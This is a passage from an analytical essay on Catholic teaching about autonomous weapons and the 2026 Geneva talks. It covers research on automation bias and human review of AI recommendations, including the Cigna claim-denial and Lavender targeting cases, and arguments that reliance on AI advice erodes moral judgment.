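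Personal responsibility requires that those who design, train, authorize and use the technology all answer for their decisions, and that others can identify and verify the chain that connects them. For the drone, this would include both the engineer who chose the training images and the officer who launched it.

*Time for moral judgment.* AI speeds up decisions, but speed and efficiency should never be the supreme motive for irreversible decisions in war. Leo sets no minimum time for these decisions. An officer who approves targets every few seconds, as some reports from recent wars describe, would plainly fail this criterion. A sailor with ten seconds to stop a missile might meet it, since saving the ship is a better motive than efficiency.

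*Protection of civilians.* Those who select targets must not confuse combatants with non-combatants or ignore the effects on defenceless people. Leo adds that any technology that makes it easier to attack without seeing human faces lowers the moral threshold of conflict. This objection would also apply to much ordinary artillery.

Leo derives requirements from these criteria and calls them non-negotiable. Investigators must be able to reconstruct how any system used in war reached a decision, so that people can't just blame "the machine". After the farmer's death, they would need the drone's images, the score it gave him and the settings its commander chose. Such records help investigators find out what went wrong, but they don't make the killing acceptable in advance, because Leo separately requires human control over the decision to use lethal force. He also wants an international framework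 to slow the arms race and protect civilians.

His requirement on control forbids delegating lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". Suppose an officer must approve every strike, and the software rates a man 93 out of 100 without showing why. The process is not automated, since the officer could refuse, but it is opaque. If she approves the strike because of the score, she has arguably delegated the decision to a process that no one understands. The rule would then limit advice as well as delegation, like the rule for Vatican City's judges. The US bishops' summary, USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare*, mentions only "automated processes", so it omits this case.

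The words "otherwise irreversible" also cover more than killing. In war they might include opening a dam or wiping a hospital's records. Applied outside war, they would raise doubts about a self-driving car that must swerve within half a second. Leo was writing about weapons and probably did not have cars in mind, but his sentence is not limited to weapons. A refused benefit claim can formally be reversed, but an eviction that follows from it may not be reversible.

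Leo also says in paragraph 192 that the "just war" theory is now outdated, though he keeps a right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". The Gospel Coalition used that theory to argue for banning autonomous weapons. InfoVaticana observes that the working paper avoids the question and argues from international humanitarian law instead. This is sensible diplomacy, since governments have accepted that law whatever they think of the pope's view of just war. But it makes the Holy See's position a little awkward, because that law's principles of distinction and proportionality are also part of the older just war theory.

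### Leo's appeal of 30 October 2026

About two weeks before the conference opened, Leo wrote on X that the future of AI is not predetermined and that people have a duty to guide it, change it "and, when necessary, reject its applications" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). He said he would value a reliable system that serves people over a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can foresee or control. He also urged the governments about to meet in Geneva to move towards a ban on LAWS.

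Leo said that AI must be "disarmed", a word he had already used in the encyclical. In the working paper, as PCh24.pl reports it, disarming a technology means accepting that people should hold back some technical capabilities, or limit them jointly, when those capabilities threaten human dignity and peace. Disarmament in this sense covers more than weapons, and the Holy See insists that it isn't opposition to progress.

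Leo said that decisions on life, freedom and the use of force must remain subject to "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". As in the evangelical statement, "oversight" could mean no more than watching a screen. Both the encyclical and the working paper of three weeks later have "control" instead, so Leo probably did not mean to relax the rule. But a government that wanted a looser treaty could quote his October wording.

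He also said that "machines are tools, not persons", which Constantin (2026) used as a headline in *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI*. This supports the argument about responsibility, since people don't put tools on trial, but it doesn't show that a tool may never select a target. Militaries have used self-guided torpedoes since the Second World War.

### Could machines obey the laws of war better?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case for autonomous weapons. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he argued that robots might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is clear that a man is armed. It feels no fear and no wish to avenge a friend. Arkin pointed to a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians.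 He proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them.

In *The Church's call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*, the Catholic bishops of England and Wales (CBCEW) grant that autonomous weapons may be more precise, kill fewer civilians and reduce the role of fear and vengeance. But they argue that human supervision matters more, and they quote the Holy See's view that compassion and insight are "neither replaceable nor programmable", even though people apply them imperfectly in the heat of war.

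That reply could lead to more civilian deaths, which the bishops don't mention. If machines would kill five civilians in the valley and soldiers would kill twenty, insisting on soldiers means fifteen more deaths. One could still hold that some ways of killing are wrong whatever the numbers, as Catholic teaching holds about deliberately killing the innocent, but the families of those fifteen people deserve to be told that this is the reason.

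A better reply relies on the difference between advice and delegation. Arkin compares a robot with an unaided soldier, but the army could give the soldier the robot's cameras and its ethical governor. The software would warn her that an apparent rifle is a pipe and block an unlawful shot, while she would decide whether to fire a lawful one. She would get much of the robot's precision and could still spare the man holding up his trousers. This works only while she has time to think and a working radio link. Jamming often cuts the link between drones and their operators in Ukraine, which is one reason armies there want drones that can finish an attack alone.

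The Holy See has also made its case harder to defend by predicting what machines can't do. Tomasi said in 2014 that autonomous weapons could never comply with the law, however many algorithms went into them. Software has since become far better at recognizing objects and following complicated rules. A machine that passed every legal test would prove Tomasi's prediction wrong without refuting the argument from conscience.

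Arkin himself supported a moratorium until robots could meet the standard. He and the Holy See could agree on one today, but he would lift it once robots met the standard, whereas the Holy See would replace it with a permanent ban on machines that target people.

A similar difference appears in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Kosloski (2026) discussed the Church's teaching alongside the dispute in *AI weapons should never be used in war, says Vatican*, a March 2026 article for the Catholic site Aleteia. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that today's leading models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, whereas Pope Leo's objection would remain even if they became reliable.

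Some Catholics disagree with the Vatican's caution. Craig Albert made a Catholic case for military AI in July 2026. Catholic tradition offers some support for such a case, since the Catechism of the Catholic Church says that legitimate defence can be a grave duty for those responsible for the lives of others. Suppose an invader sends a thousand autonomous drones at a city. If the defenders must approve each shot by hand, they may lose the city. The proposed treaty would allow machines that shoot down drones, which answers much of this objection, but it doesn't help if the only effective defence is to attack the crews who launch them. The Holy See's remaining answer is that all sides should disarm together, but Leo's rule applies even if the other side doesn't agree to disarm.

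### What counts as human control?

Governments can all endorse human control while meaning different things by it. The Holy See's wording has also changed over the years. The table shows how an army might try to satisfy each version with the drone over the valley.

| Date | The Holy See's wording | What an army might offer |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | "Meaningful human involvement" | An officer chose the valley and the mission |
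| April 2015 | No lethal robots that humans cannot effectively control | An operator can switch the drone off |
| 2021 | "Meaningful human control over weapon systems" | The commander understands the drone and limits its area and flight time |
| October 2026 | "Effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" | An officer watches the screen and can stop an attack |
| May and November 2026 | "Effective, self-aware and responsible human control" | An officer decides on each attack, knowing whom it is likely to kill |

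The 2021 phrase comes from National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots*. The encyclical's version, which the working paper repeats, is the most demanding because of the word "self-aware", which seems to require an officer to understand, at the time, that she is choosing to kill someone. Without that understanding, she could still control a drone effectively and answer for it afterwards, while hardly noticing what she is doing. No inspector could measure that understanding, so a treaty would need outward signs of it, such as a limit on how many targets one officer may approve in an hour.

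Balthasar (2026), in *Why ‘human control’ over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds*, argues that real oversight must cover a weapon's whole life, not just the moment of attack. This argument has merit because, by the time an officer sees a target, engineers have already decided what counts as a rifle and commanders how certain an identification must be, so an officer who controls only the last step inherits their mistakes.

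But an army could also use the idea as an excuse, arguing that because people controlled the design, testing and launch, nobody needs to approve the attack itself. People would then control every stage except the attack that kills the farmer. Leo rules this out by holding designers and trainers accountable and separately requiring that the decision to use lethal force stay under human control.

### What the conference decided

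Many others shared the Holy See's position in Geneva. About 130 states supported a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026). In August 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, had jointly warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", Silverman reported.

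The conference ended with a mandate for governments to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on these weapons. This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only "elements of an instrument". But the governments did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding. It could be a treaty protocol with prohibitions, or a political declaration that a state can ignore without breaking the law.

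The consensus requirement gives every party a veto, including the states that resisted regulation in 2021. Those states could hold out for "oversight" instead of "control", or for a rule that lets a commander authorize a whole mission at once. The mandate also doesn't stop anyone from building or using autonomous weapons during the talks, which the moratorium was meant to do.

Supporters of a ban could also seek a separate treaty, as willing governments did when talks under this convention failed to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The Holy See joined both of the resulting treaties. They changed the behaviour of many countries, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In its October 2025 statement, the Holy See lamented that several countries had recently withdrawn from the mine treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could keep the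 Holy See's strict wording, but it would not bind the armies most able to build such weapons.

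## Does the person with the final say really decide?

A future treaty on autonomous weapons might require an officer to approve every attack, but her approval might rarely change anything. Pope Francis warned that judges could in practice let a risk score determine their decisions, but he offered no evidence. Psychologists have been gathering such evidence since the 1990s, first from simulated cockpits and more recently from doctors who work with AI.

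To tell whether a reviewer really decides, an office has to look at what the reviewer does when the system is wrong. It can't tell from the number of approvals, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything from a good system. Researchers therefore plant errors in the advice, or pick out cases where it was mistaken, and see whether people notice.

### Doctors checking current AI models

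*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent chose to consult them. The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half the doctors. These doctors averaged 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who saw unaltered recommendations.

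No group in the trial worked without AI, so part of that gap may be the benefit of good advice rather than the damage done by bad advice. Recording each doctor's own answer first can separate the two. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, first on their own. The doctors then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, with passages from its medical sources, and could change their answers.

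The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these cases, so they did not simply defer to CORA. But they gave up a correct answer in the other 17, about a third of the cases where their judgment was most needed.

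### Acting on bad advice and missing what the machine misses

Both experiments measured errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. Automation bias also produces errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A benefits clerk makes an error of commission when she accepts a mistaken recommendation to refuse a claim, and an error of omission when she doesn't notice that a hospital letter is missing because no warning appeared on her screen.

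Aviation Today (2000) reported that in 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of people doing the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. In the experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students flew a simple simulator and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a computer that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told them that the computer sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges were always right.

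The computer gave no prompt for six events. Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of them, or 41 per cent, while students with only the gauges missed 3 per cent. Six other times, the computer made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted. Students followed these false prompts 65 per cent of the time, and only one student rejected all six.

The students thought the computer was right about 82 per cent of the time, when it was right 94 per cent of the time, so blind faith doesn't explain why they followed it. Professional pilots showed a similar gap between belief and behaviour in another simulation. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, then wrote on a questionnaire that the warning alone would not justify doing so. Yet the students with the computer did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for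 the others. An airline could reasonably accept the new errors in exchange for fewer errors in total.

Experience gives people only partial protection against wrong advice from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The researchers had invented the AI and chosen its error rate, so these figures don't predict what happens in a hospital.

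People who check AI agents face a harder version of the same task, because the error may be in one of hundreds of steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in user studies that people reading a detailed record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. The housing office's agent made this kind of error when it filled the empty income boxes with an average. In the studies, a new display that listed the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

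### Seeing the machine's answer first

A person who sees an answer before thinking about the question tends to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A benefits clerk who opens a file marked "refuse" may read the papers looking for reasons to refuse.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of showing people an AI's answer before or after they gave their own. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The 623 lay participants judged from photographs whether moles were cancerous, while the 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Some participants gave their own answer and then saw the AI's. Others saw the AI's answer from the start and later reconsidered the case with it hidden.

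Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Among doctors given a language model's written explanation, showing the advice first raised the deferential share by 19 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, both doctors and lay people did worse if they had seen its answer first.

However, the order made no difference to overall final accuracy. The AI was right about four times in five, so a doctor who relied on it probably gained as much in the cases it got right as she lost in the cases it got wrong. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would see no reason to care about the order, though a patient whose case the AI had got wrong would have good reason to.

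### Too many cases and too little time

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the workload problem as an inequality. Proper review is possible only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewers' total time. The hospital doctor with forty recommendations to approve in a four-hour morning has 240 minutes. If each needs ten minutes, she needs 400 minutes, so she would be 160 minutes short even if she saw no patients.

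When the inequality fails, reviewers have to work less carefully or leave cases waiting. AI can multiply V within weeks, while hiring and training raise C slowly. The office may not notice the damage, because it learns only of the errors its reviewers catch. If the software errs at a constant rate and reviewers catch a constant share of its errors, doubling the volume doubles the number that get through.

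Time pressure has this effect even without AI. American patent examiners get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research showing that they then search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, concludes that people monitor automation poorly when they have several tasks at once. It found this in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not fix it. Training the hospital doctor to be more vigilant would therefore do little if she still had forty recommendations to approve.

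### The cost of disagreeing

Disagreeing with software usually takes more work than clicking to accept its suggestion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. Nobody's job was at stake, and people were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took a small amount of extra effort.

Overriding the system has greater consequences at work. The recruiting director whom Lee and colleagues interviewed felt a need to defend a choice only when it went against the system. In the benefits office, a clerk who overrules a refusal may have to write a memo, and the time it takes counts against her daily target. She alone is responsible for the mistake if the claim later turns out to be fraudulent, but if she accepts a wrong refusal, she can say that the software recommended it. *Data Governance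 for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an overseer has real authority to override only if using it does not harm her career when managers measure throughput.

Skitka and her colleagues suggested something similar about their students, though they had no careers to protect. People make less effort in a group than alone, and they may treat a computer as another group member who shares the responsibility.

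A clerk who follows the software for these reasons may suspect that the refusal is wrong and still decide that contesting it isn't worth the trouble, so knowing more about AI's limits would not change what she does.

### Checking the machine with the machine's own evidence

A reviewer needs information from outside the system to find an error. The doctors in the CORA experiment had their own training, but they had agreed not to consult colleagues or textbooks, so the only documents they had were the passages CORA had chosen.

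Those passages strongly affected whether doctors switched to CORA's answer, both when it was right and when it was wrong. When a doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched to the right answer in 77 per cent of cases if at least one passage seemed to support it, and in 34 per cent if none did. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, doctors gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a passage supported CORA, and in 2 of 25 if they saw no support. A passage could be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer.

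The numbers are small, and the doctors themselves rated the passages, so the experiment doesn't prove that the passages caused the difference. But it casts doubt on the common assumption that showing sources makes people check. Chanda and colleagues suspect that people can accept a cited source in place of scrutiny.

Written explanations misled lay people in a similar way. When the AI in Orson Xu's study was wrong about a mole, a language model's explanation lowered their accuracy by 21 percentage points, compared with about 15 when they saw only the prediction. Xu told Columbia DBMI, his university department, that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, but a less experienced user may treat it as part of the evidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to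 verify.

Sources help more when the reviewer can check them against the case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested software for courts that must decide whether to rule against people who never responded to a lawsuit, often over a debt. The reviewer has to confirm that the creditor's papers meet each legal requirement, and the software points to the relevant passages. Its users were 6 per cent more accurate and spent over 25 per cent less time on each requirement. It probably helped that the answer was in the papers for anyone to check.

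### Denying claims at Cigna

In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica that Cigna, an American health insurer, let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. Software called PxDx checked each procedure and diagnosis against a list and set aside the claims that didn't match. A company doctor then signed the denials in batches. Company documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

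At that speed, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At two minutes each, they would have taken 10,000 hours. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying, "We literally click and submit." Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds, and regulators told the reporters that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records.

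Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and told ProPublica that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings.

If the reporting is right, automation bias explains little of this case. A doctor who hasn't opened the file never considers the evidence, so she can't misread it or be anchored by a recommendation. Cigna had arranged the work so that its doctors didn't need to review the evidence. PxDx was a simple matching program, so the problem did not come from advanced AI, and better AI would not necessarily remove it.

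Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty go forward, citing Cigna's requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care is needed. But he accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. A patient can't necessarily tell from a refusal letter whether a doctor or a program found the fault in the claim.

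Another plaintiff left the case through a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) on 12 August, so two remained. In a second *Joint Stipulation* (2026), twelve days later, the parties agreed to ask for more time. They were still gathering evidence, and the judge had not yet decided whether the two plaintiffs could represent other patients. So no court has ruled on whether a signature after 1.2 seconds counts as a doctor's review.

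### Approving targets proposed by Lavender

In April 2024, the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The article's unnamed intelligence sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army "almost completely relied" on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, according to the text reposted as Jews for Justice for Palestinians' *‘Lavender’*.

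Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. One source, in a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target. They used the time to make sure that the target was male. At that rate, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days.

The magazine also reported that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) noted in an opinion column. Checking that a target is male cannot reveal that the system has wrongly identified a man as a fighter. The officers had the final say and a little time, but if the account is right, they had no information that could have exposed this kind of error.

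The army denied that it worked this way, saying that the system's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions. In a statement quoted by The Conversation, it said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible. Both describe software that gathers information and a person who acts on it, but they differ over what that person did. The army may require independent examination while officers under pressure ignore the rule.

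No court or public inquiry appears to have tested either account against records of particular strikes. The records that Leo wants investigators to have could settle the dispute only if they showed what the officer opened and for how long, as well as what the software did.

### People also reject good advice

People don't always defer to machines, so a human final decision can still matter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, which found that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to the recommendations of a risk tool and then drifted back towards their earlier practice. These judges clearly kept the decision. But a judge can ignore a score as thoughtlessly as she can follow it, and returning to old habits isn't the same as judging each defendant afresh.

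Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model may have distrusted its answers or may not have known how to question it.

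In the experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who disliked AI corrected more of its labels, including some that were already right. They were still more accurate overall, because they let fewer wrong labels through. A sceptical reviewer may therefore be worth having even if she sometimes rejects correct output.

Wrong advice hardly changed the accuracy of Xu's primary care doctors. This seems to be the best evidence that people can resist such advice, but it is limited because the doctors named the right disease first in only 11.5 per cent of cases without help, so they had few correct answers to lose. Medical students deferred more than the doctors on the same task, which suggests that expertise protects people to some extent.

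Evidence from ordinary clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's assessment from the notes of doctors who did not. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the assessment wholesale, but the notes would also look alike if the doctors had paid little attention to it.

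### Is a person with AI better than AI alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. It reported differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI.

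The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that combining them produced a gain of 0.46 over the person alone where people outperformed the AI, and a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. People who are good at a task can presumably also tell when to take advice on it, while those who are worse at it than the AI will often overrule it when it is right.

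Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 update covers 420 papers. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53, and fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. The results also vary so widely that neither average can be used to predict the result in a particular office, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

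In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors used such findings to argue in the medical journal *JAMA* that where AI is consistently better than doctors, doctors who check its work will probably make the results worse, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They blame distrust of algorithms, which is strongest among experts, and the loss of skill that comes with relying on AI. The four concede that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and two of them have financial interests in medical AI.

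Their argument is a serious problem for anyone who defends a human final decision only because people catch errors. *Antiqua et Nova* says that decisions on treatment must stay with a person because doctors answer for their patients, and that reason would still hold. But a hospital that kept the rule on those grounds would have to admit that some patients might get worse treatment because of it.

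### A reviewer with 240 cases

A conscientious reviewer can make things worse, as an invented example shows. A benefits office asks one official to check its software's decisions. She has 240 cases in an eight-hour day, which gives her two minutes for each if she takes no breaks. The software is wrong in 24 of them, but she doesn't know which.

She catches 6 of the software's 24 errors. She also overturns 11 correct decisions, perhaps because something in the file looked odd at a glance. Together with the 18 errors she missed, that makes 29 wrong decisions that go out with her signature. There would have been 24 if the office had sent out the software's decisions unread.

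She changed 17 outcomes, so she did not simply approve everything the software produced. An auditor would find that she agreed with the software in 93 per cent of cases. A perfect reviewer would have agreed in 90 per cent, so her rate would not concern the auditor.

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more than she introduces. The office has nine sound decisions for every faulty one, so she must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a faulty decision as a sound one. She overturned 25 per cent of the faulty decisions and about 5 per cent of the sound ones, a ratio of only about five to one. The table shows what happens if one thing changes. Where the software's error rate changes, she still overturns the same percentages of faulty and sound decisions, rounded to whole cases.

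| Change | Errors caught | Sound decisions overturned | Errors after review | Errors without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 11 | 29 | 24 |
| She overturns fewer sound decisions | 6 | 4 | 22 | 24 |
| She catches more errors | 14 | 11 | 21 | 24 |
| The software errs in 60 cases | 15 | 9 | 54 | 60 |
| The software errs in 12 cases | 3 | 12 | 21 | 12 |
| She reads only 48 doubtful cases | 12 | 2 | 14 | 24 |

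The office could get the second result by requiring a stated reason for every change, but this would make real errors harder to correct. The third result would probably require more time for each case, or information the software didn't have, such as what a claimant says in a phone call.

The better the software, the less her review helps. At her present rates, she reduces errors only if the software errs in at least about 41 of the 240 cases. If the office buys better software that errs in only 12, her review nearly doubles the number of wrong decisions, even though she works exactly as before. With software that errs once in a hundred cases, she would have to be 99 times as likely to overturn a faulty decision as a sound one to avoid adding errors.

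In the last row, the software picks out 48 cases as doubtful and she has ten minutes for each. The figures assume that 16 of the 24 errors are among them and that she catches 12. This arrangement leaves fewer errors than any other in the table, but it depends on how well the software identifies doubtful cases, and nobody reads the decisions for the other 192 claimants.

The table also gives every error equal weight. If all 6 errors she caught were wrongful refusals, and all 11 she introduced were payments to people who did not quite qualify, she cost the office some money but kept 6 people from losing an income they were entitled to. If the 11 errors she introduced were refusals, 11 people lost an income they were entitled to.

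## Does relying on AI advice weaken moral judgment?

The calculation about the official with 240 cases a day was based on her continuing to catch a quarter of the software's errors. Writers in the virtue tradition would expect her to get worse at this. They hold that good judgment is a habit that needs practice, and someone who mostly accepts advice gets little practice. She could have the final say for years and still lose the ability to judge cases well.

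### Prudence as a habit

Aristotle taught that people acquire virtues by practice, much as they acquire skills. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, gives honesty as an example. A child learns it by telling the truth, at first by copying an honest person. With practice she comes to value honesty for itself, and she also learns to judge whom to tell, when, and how much, which requires prudence.

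Skill is only part of a virtue. Aristotle thought a virtuous person must also choose the right act for its own sake and from a settled character. A benefits clerk who spots hardship easily but ignores it when she is behind on her daily target has the skill without the virtue. But a kind clerk who can't recognize hardship will refuse the wrong people, so losing the skill would damage the virtue too.

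Aquinas agreed that this kind of prudence takes experience and time. He also held that a habit can fade merely because someone stops using it. He thought regular use keeps contrary passions and stray imaginings in check, and that they return when the use stops. A clerk who no longer asks why claimants miss deadlines may begin to assume the reasons out of impatience.

Aquinas described another kind of prudence, which God gives with grace and which doesn't come from practice. It covers what a person needs for salvation. A Catholic could therefore believe that years of following software would weaken a clerk's judgment of benefit claims without affecting her standing before God.

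Aquinas also considered the objection that someone might act well by following another person's good counsel, without being prudent himself. This closely fits the case of AI advice. Aquinas replied that such a person does a good deed, but not yet in a fully good way, because his own reason isn't directing him. On this view, a clerk who merely followed perfect advice would miss part of a good life even if her abilities never faded.

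### Vallor's account of moral deskilling

Moral deskilling occurs when people lose the ability to make moral judgments because they lack practice. Vallor adapted the idea from research on factories, where automated machine tools had made machinists' skills less valuable. Her 2013 paper was about soldiers, and in 2015 she extended the argument to new media and social robots.

Her point about supervisors matters most when a human makes the final decision. She argues that a person is fit to override a decision only if they have expertise in making decisions of that kind, which comes from making them repeatedly, learning from mistakes and accepting correction from experts. The first officials to review the benefits software will have spent years deciding claims themselves. Their successors may have done nothing but review, so the office would lose this expertise as the first officials left.

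Vallor doubts that ethics textbooks or simulators could replace the practice, because a simulated killing lacks the moral weight of a real one. She also thinks the loss would be regrettable even if machines produced equal or better results.

She doesn't treat the loss as inevitable, and calls deskilling an empirical question whose answer depends on the setting. Computers, for example, freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work. She also concedes that organizations can cause deskilling without computers, by making people follow rigid templates and decision trees.

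Hovd (2023) disagrees with Vallor in *Tools of war and virtue*, arguing that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing the right traits. Suppose the benefits office buys its software and then dismisses the staff who used to visit claimants at home. The clerk may be as perceptive as ever, but she has nobody to send when a file looks wrong. Both kinds of loss could happen in the same office, and better moral training for the clerk would repair only the loss of individual traits that Vallor describes.

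### Catholic and Protestant versions

Catholic writers can describe this problem using Aquinas's distinction between a human act, which comes from deliberation, and something a person merely does, such as scratching his beard absent-mindedly. The philosopher Russell Hittinger, quoted in Catholic Moral Theology's *How Technology Obscures Moral Agency*, argues that modern technology often replaces the human act and not just repetitive labour. A clerk who clicks "approve" without deliberating has done something close to Aquinas's second category. But Hittinger's other examples include the cinema, which he says supplants prayer and other recreation, so his argument is too broad to show that AI advice is especially harmful.

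*Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a book by a group of theologians and philosophers working with the Vatican's culture department, starts from Pope Francis's idea of encounter. On this view, people become themselves through relationships with God and with others who can make demands on them. This adds to the argument from habit by suggesting that a clerk needs practice with people as well as with problems. Paul Scherz, one of the book's editors, had earlier contrasted prudence with the modern effort to control the future by calculating risks, in *Tomorrow's Troubles* (2022).

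Martin Luther gave Protestants a reason to be wary of the argument from habit when, in 1517, he rejected Aristotle's claim that people become righteous by doing righteous acts. But Luther was writing about how sinners are made right with God, so a Lutheran can still think that an official gets better at judging claims by judging them. The New Testament's Letter to the Hebrews describes mature believers as people trained by practice to tell good from evil. The Brentwood Statement, drafted by Southern Baptists, makes a similar argument when it objects that a pastor who hands over his ministry to AI misses a chance to grow.

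### What the Vatican texts warn about

Official Catholic texts mention dependence on AI several times, but mostly in relation to abilities other than moral judgment. *Antiqua et Nova*, issued by two Vatican departments, warns users in paragraph 46 not to become "overly dependent" on AI for their decisions. Its stated concern is that society already relies heavily on technology, and it doesn't say that judgment fades with disuse.

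*Antiqua et Nova* says in paragraph 67 that AI can deskill workers and erode their sense of agency and capacity to innovate by making them keep up with machines and confining them to rigid tasks. Paragraph 81 says that students may lose the ability to do some things without help. Pope Leo XIV quotes the passage on workers in paragraph 150 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, which gives it more authority but no new support.

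Leo comes closer to the argument from virtue in paragraph 100, where he writes that quick and easy answers can encourage excessive reliance and "weaken personal creativity and judgment". This passage is about private use, so it would cover a man who asks a chatbot whether to forgive his brother.

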